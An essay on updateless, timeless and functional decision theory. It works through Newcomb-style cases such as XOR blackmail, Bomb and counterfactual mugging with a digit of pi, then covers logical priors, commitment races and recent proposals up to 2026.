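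Dai then explained that conditioning still seemed simpler to him, as it had in 2009, and that he knew of no compelling argument for the graph. He agreed that the evidential version of UDT had unresolved problems and was happy for people to explore the alternative, but he wasn't convinced it would solve them. He also thought that if he put his name on a paper about a causal-style theory, readers would wonder what had changed his mind.

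According to LessWrong's entry on timeless decision theory, Dai meant UDT to be much closer in spirit to evidential decision theory. The entry treats FDT as TDT's successor because FDT corrects the "fundamental mistake" of updating and keeps the idea of logical causality.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a footnote. They didn't use it because they had no formal definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false mathematical statement. Their own version is also incomplete, because it requires a graph of everything that depends on the decision function's output, and nobody yet knows how to discover these dependencies in general. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

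The paper's main examples against evidential decision theory don't settle the dispute with Dai. In XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest Predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask for $1,000. The Predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or the house has termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent that receives the letter reasons that the house is free of termites if it pays and infested if it doesn't, so it pays. An FDT agent refuses, because its output doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

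A UDT agent that conditions on its output also refuses. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% before the letter arrives. Termites then cost the agent $10,000 on average under either policy. An agent that would pay also loses $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites, which brings its expected loss to $10,990. The evidential agent's mistake is to use the letter and its own choice together as evidence about the termites. It is the same mistake as in Drescher's case with the distant digit of pi, and an agent can avoid it by not updating, whether or not it uses a graph.

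The cosmic ray problem doesn't support the case for a graph either. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice. If that happens, the agent must also pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An evidential agent that is already almost certain to take the $1 would see taking the $100 as a sign that a ray had struck, so it takes the $1. If it instead conditions on the output of its decision computation, a ray is equally unlikely for both outputs, so it takes the $100.

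### Blackmail, and how much an agent has to forget

Yudkowsky and Soares also use a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. When the demand arrives, evidential and causal agents pay, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because the blackmailer would probably have foreseen a refusal and not started the program.

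Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000 every time. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after it has received the demand and knows that she has misjudged it. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

It is less clear what an intervention on the output should do to an observation that depends on that output. In an ordinary causal graph, an agent can't already have observed the effects of an act that it has yet to perform. But a hitchhiker who sees that it has reached the city has observed something downstream of its output. *Operationalizing FDT* compares four ways of defining the intervention:

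| | Keeps observations downstream of the output | Forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into the output | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays |
| Leaves those arrows in place | Refuses to pay the driver (evidential decision theory) | Pays |

To pay the driver, the agent only has to forget observations downstream of its output, and it can still condition on everything else, including how a coin landed. If it also cuts the arrows, it is close to TDT as Yudkowsky described it in 2009, and it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Parfit's hitchhiker is a good argument against causal and evidential theory, but it doesn't show that an agent should give up updating altogether.

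### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill published a critique of FDT in 2019, which *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes at length and answers point by point. In his best-known case, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A long-dead Predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted you would take Left. Her note says she predicted Right. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

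Suppose that the simulated version of you also saw a bomb in Left, and that burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. MacAskill gives no figure, but the choice of figure hardly matters. Before you look in the boxes, the two policies have these expected losses:

- Take Left even if it contains a bomb: 10^-24 × $10,000,000 = $10^-17, far less than a trillionth of a cent.
- Take Right if Left contains a bomb: just under $100.

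Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. But once you have seen the bomb and updated, Left costs you $10 million for certain and Right costs $100.

| | Loss from Left | Loss from Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT and FDT | $10^-17 | $100 | Left |
| TDT as Yudkowsky describes it, if unsure of its own choice | $10^-17 | $100 | Left |
| TDT conditioning on everything observed | $10 million | $100 | Right |
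| Causal and evidential decision theory | $10 million | $100 | Right |

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a TDT agent recomputes whether there is a bomb, even though it can see one, because the bomb depends on its output. As with other fallible Predictors, its choice also depends on the probability it had assigned beforehand to taking Right. With these numbers, it takes Left as long as that probability was more than about 1 in 10^19.

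Bomb is therefore a problem for Yudkowsky's original TDT as well as for UDT and FDT. Anyone who finds taking Left absurd has to reject both the refusal to update on coin tosses and the rule that an agent should recompute facts it has already seen if they depend on its output.

MacAskill objects that an FDT agent takes Left knowing that it will burn. This violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb there, and quotes a commenter who compares the objection to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for boarding it. The comparison defends the policy of taking Left but not the act itself, because the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, whereas the agent knows about the bomb.

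Another commenter thought the two sides were reading the problem differently. Most people assume the scene MacAskill describes is really happening. A UDT agent treats "you see a bomb" as a possible input for which its policy must specify an output. A Predictor can work out that output even if the agent never receives the input, so whether the scene happens depends on the agent's policy. Someone objected that anything happening to him was real by definition. The commenter replied that seeing something happen doesn't prove it is happening, because a Predictor's evaluation of the agent would include the same experience.

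This reply works best if the Predictor is never wrong. MacAskill's Predictor occasionally makes mistakes, so a few people who would take Left do face the bomb. However, she predicts by simulation, so even an updating agent may have a reason to take Left, because it might be the simulation, as in counterfactual mugging. The case would be cleaner if the Predictor used some other accurate method.

### Does doing better on average make an act rational?

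Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in 2018. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which a blackmailer demands $1 to keep secret something that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. If you were the kind of person who refuses, you probably wouldn't have received the demand, but he replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

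Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the claim that FDT agents do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on what we compare. Among people who have already been blackmailed, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should count that too. But the engineer's choice would depend on the environment, and it would be a mistake to build an FDT agent for a world where somebody punishes FDT agents.

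Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on how the agent acts, yet an FDT agent always loses, while a causal agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unfair to the FDT agent, but they have no general way to turn it into an equivalent test for the causal agent.

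Schwarz describes another case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A causal agent in his place would have no children and be happier.

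But the causal agent owes his existence to a father who followed FDT. If the father had also reasoned causally, he would have remained childless. Likewise, the causal entry in Dai's tournament for AIs scores well because its opponents run TDT. Updating also matters here, because a son who conditions on his own existence has no reason to have children, even if he recognises that his decision and his father's depend on the same function.

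In a related objection, MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. He says causal and evidential theorists offer criteria of rightness, while Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best procedure to run over a lifetime. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* largely accepts this, but replies that the procedure is what matters to people designing AI systems. That is a sensible aim for a designer, but Schwarz can still say that the best design sometimes produces irrational acts.

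Schwarz also suggests getting some of the same benefits by changing what a causal agent cares about. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it reasons causally. One that is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay blackmailers, who will then have less reason to approach it. Schwarz would build a causal agent that cared about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours.

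Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument that avoids Schwarz's objection about averages, because the FDT agent and the causal agent face the same situation. In Death in Damascus, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will collect it there. The agent can stay in Damascus, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. An FDT agent realises that Death will find it in either city, so it stays and saves the money. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so whichever city it expects to choose, it prefers the other.

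Suppose the causal agent settles on being about equally likely to choose either option. It then calculates a 50% chance of survival, although it knows that Death will be wherever it goes. Someone offers to sell it, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide really would give it a 50% chance of surviving, which it values at $1,000,000. But by its own calculation the coin doesn't improve its chances, so it declines. This is a serious difficulty for causal decision theory. It supports taking the consequences of the output into account, as TDT and UDT both do, but has no bearing on whether to update.

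### Which function is the agent computing?

FDT requires a fact about which physical systems depend on the agent's decision function, and MacAskill doubts that there always is one. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the foreign calculator's users take the sign to mean "negative", the machines compute different functions, but if they take it to mean "positive", the machines compute the same function in different notation. He argues that the physical facts don't determine which description is right, so they can't determine whether a Predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

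*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both machines contain a part that finds the correct answer, and the foreign one then changes the sign. They depend on the same function whatever their users take the signs to mean. Someone who knows how both machines work can infer either display from the other, and an agent may not need more than this to make good decisions. Dai's original definition didn't require two programs to be the same either. MacAskill's objection is harder to answer for FDT's graph, because someone has to decide which functions get their own nodes.

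He also considers a Predictor that relies on a statistical regularity. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the Predictor might look only at people's nationality. The forecast then doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's original motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to rest on how the Predictor worked. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the recommendation and says the original motivation is irrelevant.

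If we gradually turn a mere regularity into a Predictor, FDT must at some point switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference. But dependence can be a matter of degree. With the standard payoffs, an FDT agent takes only box B once doing so raises the chance that the box is full by more than 0.1 percentage points. The recommendation changes suddenly at that threshold, but the two options are almost equally good there, as in any close decision.

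Schwarz questions why the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which might be true. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the Predictor forecasts the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently.

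Their answer is stronger for the twin prisoner's dilemma than for Newcomb's problem. If the agent had been using a different function, a Predictor who examined the agent would have found that function, so Schwarz's supposition is enough to recommend one-boxing. But the agent's twin in the prisoner's dilemma would still have the old function. To reach cooperation, the agent has to suppose that the function it shares with its twin has a different output.

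### A price for every theory

Some defenders of FDT accept that taking Left in Bomb is strange, but argue that the alternatives are no better. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* uses a case from the philosopher Jack Spencer. Box 3 always contains $40. If the Predictor expected the agent to take Box 3, Boxes 1 and 2 contain $50 each. If she expected the agent to take Box 1 or Box 2, that box is empty and the other contains $100.

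A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Boxes 1 and 2 contain an average of $50, so at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more, and the agent never takes Box 3. The Predictor foresees which box the agent will take and leaves that box empty.

Now suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. In Room 1 it gets $10. In Room 2 it plays Spencer's game, and the Predictor makes her forecast only after the agent has entered. The causal agent foresees that it would leave Room 2 with nothing, so it takes the $10. It could have entered Room 2 and taken $40, as an FDT agent does. For people impressed by Bomb, the essay replaces the $10 with burning to death and the $40 with a cookie. The other two boxes contain a year of torment and a very long period of bliss. In this version, the causal agent burns to death every time, though it could have had the cookie.

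Evidential decision theory has a different problem, which is that its agent will pay to avoid information. If someone threatened to tell the agent the forecast in Newcomb's problem, it would pay up to $998,999 not to hear it, even though it could listen and still take one box. FDT avoids both results but gives up a principle very close to Guaranteed Payoffs. According to the essay, this is the best of the three principles to give up. That judgement is reasonable, but the trilemma shows only that no theory can satisfy all three.

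### Keeping to a plan

A causal theorist could try to avoid the problem with the two rooms by entering Room 2 planning to take the $40 and keeping to that plan. Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice. A resolute agent updates its beliefs on everything it observes, but carries out its earlier plan even if another act now looks better. The agent that takes $10 in Room 1 is "sophisticated", meaning that it expects its later self to abandon the plan and chooses accordingly.

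*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* objects that the same resoluteness would justify leaving box A behind when both boxes are transparent and full. Causal theorists can't appeal to resoluteness in the two rooms and then reject FDT because it sometimes recommends an act that is certain to turn out worse.

Resolute choice still differs from UDT. If a resolute agent and a UDT agent hear about counterfactual mugging before the coin toss, both plan to pay on tails and then do so. In Nesov's story, however, the agent hears about the game only after the toss. A resolute agent then has no earlier plan to keep, so resoluteness gives it no reason to pay, while a UDT agent still pays.

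The philosopher David Gauthier took a middle position, holding that it is rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had never made it. Under his rule, an agent leaves box A behind when box B is full, because without the commitment it would probably have found box B empty. In Bomb, it pays $100 to take Right, because keeping a commitment to Left would kill it. In counterfactual mugging, it refuses to pay after tails, because without the commitment it would still have its $100.

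Gauthier's rule thus agrees with Yudkowsky's description of TDT on counterfactual mugging and the full transparent boxes, and avoids the recommendation in Bomb that most people find hardest to accept. But MacAskill's Predictor would foresee that a follower of Gauthier's rule takes Right, so the follower would almost always find a bomb and pay $100.

By 2026, some writers were separating three questions that are often treated as one in these arguments: how to score a gamble, what to suppose when considering an option, and how a choice made before an observation should relate to one made after it. TDT, UDT and FDT all score gambles by expected utility, so they differ only on the other two.

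Another recent proposal treats FDT as a theory of commitment and doesn't dispute its critics' use of the word "rational". Nearly everyone agrees that if you can bind yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts well, you should. On this view, you should therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment and then faces the bomb takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, who accepted a minute risk of death. She doesn't have to believe that she is changing the past or that taking Left is rational in itself.

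Schwarz could accept much of this, because he already grants that a disposition can be worth having even if it leads to irrational acts. Unlike a plan for one particular game, a general commitment also covers games the person had never heard of when she made it. But it can't influence a forecast made before she committed. Supporters of such commitments answer that hardly anyone will have modelled a person closely enough before then for this to matter. That seems fair for humans, but UDT makes no exception for earlier forecasts, so it goes further than a commitment that takes effect only once it is made.

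## Declining to update on mathematical facts, and the choice of a prior, 2009 to 2026

An agent that follows Dai's rule doesn't update on what it sees or hears, but it still learns by calculating, because it can find its best output only by working out how the world programs would run. In the 2009 discussions, Dai wrote that a UDT agent rules out possibilities only through its own calculations. Nesov thought that the agent shouldn't update on its calculations either.

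### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, from September 2009, replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega says it has calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid if it were even.

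The calculation is the same as for the coin. Someone who has never looked up the digit gives each possibility a 50% probability, so paying has an expected value of $4,950. For someone who has calculated that the digit is 8, paying loses $100.

A UDT agent with a slow computer pays, because Omega's announcement is only an input. With a faster computer, the same agent works out the digit before it decides, and refuses. Even an unfinished or unreliable calculation can matter. If the agent assigns probability p to the digit being even, paying is worth (1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100, which is positive when p is below about 99.01%. At 99% the agent still pays, for an expected gain of $1. The answer given by Dai's original theory therefore depends on how much arithmetic the agent has done.

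To choose from the earlier state of ignorance, the agent would keep the 50% even after finding the 8. It could still give the right answer if asked, but would not use it when comparing paying with refusing. People call this logical updatelessness.

A TDT agent refuses to pay no matter how slow its computer is. It treats the digit the same way it treats the coin, whether Omega told it the digit or it calculated the digit itself.

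### What Omega has to imagine

Dai at first thought that an agent would profit by updating on its own calculations. Suppose the agent works out the digit and pays only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent to see what it would do. The simulated agent also finds an odd digit and pays, so the real agent collects $10,000.

Nesov answered that Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. When the digit is odd, Omega can't learn this by running the agent's program unaltered. He imagined that one step in the program calculates the digit and tests whether it is odd. Omega replaces the result of that step with "even" and runs the rest. An agent that pays only when the digit is odd then refuses in the simulation and gets nothing.

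| Policy | Omega runs the program unaltered | Omega replaces the result first |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

Dai then asked what Omega would do if the number in question were 0. He saw no objective answer to what an agent would do if 0 were odd, and he thought the same of the digit of pi. Omega's answer has to depend on the details of its code. An agent that knew those details would rewrite itself to make Omega reach the profitable answer, so if such problems count, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent. Nesov replied that the two cases differ only in difficulty. An agent's knowledge of one remote digit comes from a single procedure, which is easy to find and alter, whereas its knowledge that 0 is even affects almost everything it thinks.

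Dai also suggested that the surgery makes an agent unsure of its own code. An agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether it is the original or the altered copy in a world where the digit is odd, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. This argument doesn't require impossible worlds, and a TDT agent that cared only about the original's money would accept it too. As in the coin version, it works only if Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent.

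### Writing a successor

An example Dai gave in March 2012 made the argument for logical updatelessness harder to dismiss. An agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that could hold either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If a certain digit of pi had been different, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could hold either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control should make what the other wanted. That agreement gives the paperclip agent a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10^10. But the agent has now checked the digit, and keeping the agreement means making no paperclips.

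In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev imagined an AI that has to write a successor program to face the version of counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but its successor will be able to, and the AI receives whatever the successor earns. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on unknown digits at all will accept, so it writes a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

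If an agent should always do what it would have programmed a successor to do, it needs a permanent "logical prior" over mathematical statements, which Slepnev found startling. The digit may be as obvious to a powerful successor as 2 + 2 = 4, and by paying, the successor would make a sacrifice for a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

Several readers tried to resolve the problem. One said that the question "what would you have done if you had verified that the digit was even?" has no answer when the digit is odd. Slepnev liked the idea that Omega could use whichever conclusion about the agent has the shorter proof, but Dai asked why an agent should lose money just because its digit happened to have a short proof. Nesov himself now leaned towards refusing. He argued that a UDT agent learns from an ordinary observation which part of a fixed collection of possible worlds it is in, whereas a mathematical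 discovery changes what the agent thinks the collection contains, and with it the value of every policy.

Slepnev usefully separated two questions. He thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to "What kind of AI should I write?", but that Dai was asking which decision theory to follow himself, a question that seemed much harder. For example, a TDT agent would write a successor that paid if it had to write it before it knew the digit, but one that refused if it had already worked out that the digit was even.

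### Which prior, and from which moment?

Suppose an agent calculates the first 1,000 digits of pi in its first minute and the first 10,000 in its first hour. If it fixes its logical prior after a minute, it will pay Omega when the bet depends on the 10,000th digit but refuse when it depends on the 500th. If it waits an hour, it will refuse in both cases, giving up a policy that had an expected value of $4,950 after the first minute. Neither UDT1 nor UDT1.1 specifies when the agent should fix its prior.

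Going back to the earliest possible prior doesn't help, because an agent that has calculated nothing can't tell which policies are good. It has to do some mathematics first, and any result it finds might be one it would have done better to ignore.

An agent that learns a fact can use it wherever it helps, but loses the ability to coordinate with the versions of itself that would have existed if the fact had been different. In February 2024, after working with Abram Demski on a formal version of logical updatelessness, Martín Soto argued that every possible piece of information poses this trade-off and that no general rule resolves it. The agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. It could avoid the trade-off if it could foresee exactly when it would need a fact, but real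 agents rarely know this much about their future. For example, an agent that knew a particular digit of pi would come up only in a television quiz could resolve to calculate the digit there and forget it afterwards.

Yudkowsky denied that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn. He replied that learning, for such an agent, just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so information can't harm it unless somebody sets out to punish it for knowing something. His reply is right about an agent that has already found its best policy, but Soto's difficulty concerns an agent that is still looking for one and has to learn things to find it.

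The content of the prior matters as well as its date. In ordinary cases a poor prior does little lasting harm, because an updateless agent responds to evidence just as an updating one does. But a poor prior can do lasting harm when a Predictor is involved. If the agent's prior gave too much weight to No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, the agent would keep refusing even after Omega had appeared. A TDT agent would instead lower the probability it assigned to No-mega.

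There is also little hope of finding one prior that suits every agent. In the discussion of a 2023 post by Dai, a researcher argued for this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent following any sane theory swerves when the other car contains only a rock on the accelerator. If there were a single ideal theory, two agents that followed it would have to treat each other symmetrically, so neither could always go straight and win. The rock would therefore do better against an agent following the ideal theory than another such agent would. The researcher concluded that different priors do well in different worlds and that the choice among them is subjective. Dai said he would find that answer "pretty unsatisfying".

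### Commitment races

Chicken also shows how agents that fix their policies early can harm one another. Suppose each driver gets 5 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 10. If neither swerves, each loses 100. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and then responds sensibly, will swerve if the other has thrown away the steering wheel. An opponent who expects this will throw away the wheel, so each driver wants to do it first.

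*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalised the difficulty to all agents that judge actions purely by their consequences. Such agents give in to any threat they know is fixed, so each gains by fixing its own threats before it learns about anybody else's. This advantage depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on clock time. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once.

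An agent decides how early to commit by consulting its prior. If it thinks there is a 97% chance that the other driver will swerve, it calculates:

- Going straight: 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7.
- Swerving: 0.97 × 5 = 4.85.

It therefore commits to going straight. If the other driver has the same prior and reasons the same way, both commit and each loses 100, though neither has made an error by its own standards. Thinking longer might have revealed the danger, but each driver had a reason to avoid it, because what it learned about the other might have made it give way.

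The agents don't have to be aggressive for this to happen. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If each has bound itself to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 117, each regards the other as a bully, and they fight.

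One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that agents face pressure to commit early, before they are wise enough to do so. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and much depends on how confident agents are that others will give way. Soto points out that an agent with a very cautious prior would keep learning, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems would coordinate easily through a shared form of updatelessness.

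A TDT agent can end up in these races even though it updates. If the other driver threw away the steering wheel without forecasting anything, the agent takes this as settled and swerves. But if he did it because he expected the agent to swerve, his commitment depends on the agent's output. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent recomputes that commitment, concludes that he would not have made it against an agent that goes straight, and may go straight itself. Two agents that reason like this can crash. Yudkowsky had encountered this problem in 2009, in the tournament for AIs, when he said it was an open question which side gets to commit first.

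A TDT agent that foresees such encounters also has reason to rewrite itself in advance, as it does before counterfactual mugging. It must then use its current beliefs to decide what its new self will treat as fixed, so TDT lets an agent avoid choosing a permanent prior only until it rewrites itself.

### Dai's list of open problems

In September 2023, Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he wasn't sure UDT was even on the right track. He explained that it had looked promising because it seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between copies and anthropic reasoning all at once, and because nobody yet knew how long the remaining problems would stay open. He listed seven of these problems and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of them.

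Four of the seven have nothing to do with updating, and TDT shares them:

- A causal agent can outscore the TDT or UDT agents it plays against, as in the tournament.
- Game theory is more confusing for agents who take account of logical dependence than for causal agents.
- People can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions depend on one another.
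- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what follows from a false supposition about an output.

The list also includes commitment races and the difficulty of making logical updatelessness work. Two other questions on it are whether UDT should turn disputes about anthropic probability into disputes about preferences, and where those preferences would come from. A TDT agent has ordinary probabilities and doesn't need such preferences, but in the green rooms those probabilities lead it to accept a losing bet.

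The remaining problem concerns indexical preferences, which refer to oneself. Suppose someone is about to make a copy of you, and copy 1 will be able to pay $1 to give copy 2 $100. If you care only about yourself and think you are equally likely to wake up as either copy, you value a policy of paying at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1 = $49.50. After you wake as copy 1, paying only costs you $1, so you refuse. You would have wanted to bind yourself to pay beforehand, so your preferences are not reflectively consistent.

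UDT avoids the conflict by not allowing such preferences. Dai's utility function takes complete histories of the world programs, and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me". The function can favour copy 2 over copy 1, but not whichever copy is doing the calculating. Human beings do seem to care about themselves in this way, which Dai saw as a difficulty. A reader compared this to impatience that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer, and argued that rational copies would negotiate until they agreed. That may be good advice for someone who hasn't been copied yet, but it is hard to see why copy 1 should negotiate when it already has what it wants.

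TDT allows an agent to care about itself in this way. A TDT agent that wakes as copy 1 keeps its $1, and would have rewritten itself the day before if it could.

### Letting the agent learn

Most proposals since then try to let an agent learn from some of its calculations without acting on all of them. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from September 2013, illustrates this aim with two offers about the same digit of pi. The agent should pay when the offer is a version of counterfactual mugging, but when it is a plain bet on the digit, the agent should calculate the digit and bet accordingly. One way to achieve this is to think briefly, choose a policy, and then think for longer while carrying it out. While its credence is still 50%, the agent can see that paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 and that calculating before betting wins every plain bet, so it includes both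 in its policy. The short period of thinking serves as the logical prior, so its length is still a free choice.

Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in July 2023, deals with possibilities the agent hadn't thought of when it formed its prior. The agent doesn't update on ordinary evidence, but when it becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its policy as though it had considered it from the beginning. This makes an ignorant prior less dangerous. Soto accepts that it may identify some sensible commitments, but he doesn't think it removes the trade-off.

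The most detailed attempt is a sequence of posts by the LessWrong contributor Diffractor, who set out to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) distinguishes observations that an agent can plan for from those it can't. An agent can write down in advance what to do if a coin lands heads, but not what to do for every thought that might occur to it during a long calculation. The guiding idea is that a greater ability to think should never leave an agent worse off than if it had committed itself and ignored what it learned.

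One part of the theory concerns whether to choose an action now or leave the choice to one's later, better-informed self. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the most doubtful assumption in the argument for waiting is this:

Expected utility of choosing A now ≤ the value that I expect my later self to assign to A, if I wait

Suppose guess A pays 10 if an unknown digit is even and guess B pays 10 if it is odd. Either guess is worth 5 now. The agent expects its later self to value A at 10 or at 0 with equal probability, which also averages 5, so the assumption holds. But the later self will know the digit and can pick whichever guess is worth 10, so waiting is worth 10 rather than 5. In general, if the assumption holds for every action and the agent's choice in one case doesn't affect its results in another, choosing the best action after learning is at least as good on average as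 choosing one before.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* says the assumption fails when the agent can predict that its later self will misjudge the options, or when it faces an opponent who can see commitments made now but isn't clever enough to anticipate what the later self will do. In the game of chicken above, such an opponent swerves if the agent commits to going straight, which is worth 10. Suppose that if the agent waits, the opponent is equally likely to go straight or swerve. Going straight is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the agent should commit now.

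Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi shows why the proviso is needed. Before the digit is known, paying has an expected value of $4,950. The later self will value paying at −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, which also averages $4,950, so the assumption holds. If the later self could choose separately in each case, it would refuse when the digit was even and commit to paying when it was odd, for an average of $5,000. But Omega rewards agents on odd digits only if they would pay on even ones, so a later self that considers only its own case refuses and earns nothing either way. It has to keep counting the effect of its choice in the case it has ruled out, and a complete theory would have to explain how. Diffractor promised an algorithm in the eighth of ten planned posts, but the sequence's contents page lists only the first five.

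Other recent work is about limiting the damage when agents have already made binding commitments. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two agents headed for war might agree to simulate it instead and divide what they would have fought over according to the result. They can agree to this without sharing a prior or an idea of fairness.

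An agent can also combine the values of possible worlds differently. Demski posted a "Geometric UDT" in November 2025, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*. In the geometric approach to rationality that Scott Garrabrant developed, an agent can compare possible worlds by a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average in Dai's formula. For two equally likely worlds, this is the square root of the product of their values. Suppose an agent has $1,000 when Omega asks for $100. If it would pay, it ends up with $900 or $11,000, for a geometric mean of about $3,146. If it would refuse, it has $1,000 either way, so it pays. An agent with only $100 would end up with $0 or $10,100 if it would pay, for a geometric mean of zero, so it refuses.

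An agent that reasons this way won't ruin itself in one possible world for a prize in another, however large. This would help when Omega demands something terrible in return for a benefit that never arrives. It would also protect the agent from the worst effects of a poor prior, though the agent would still have to decide which worlds to count and how much weight to give each.
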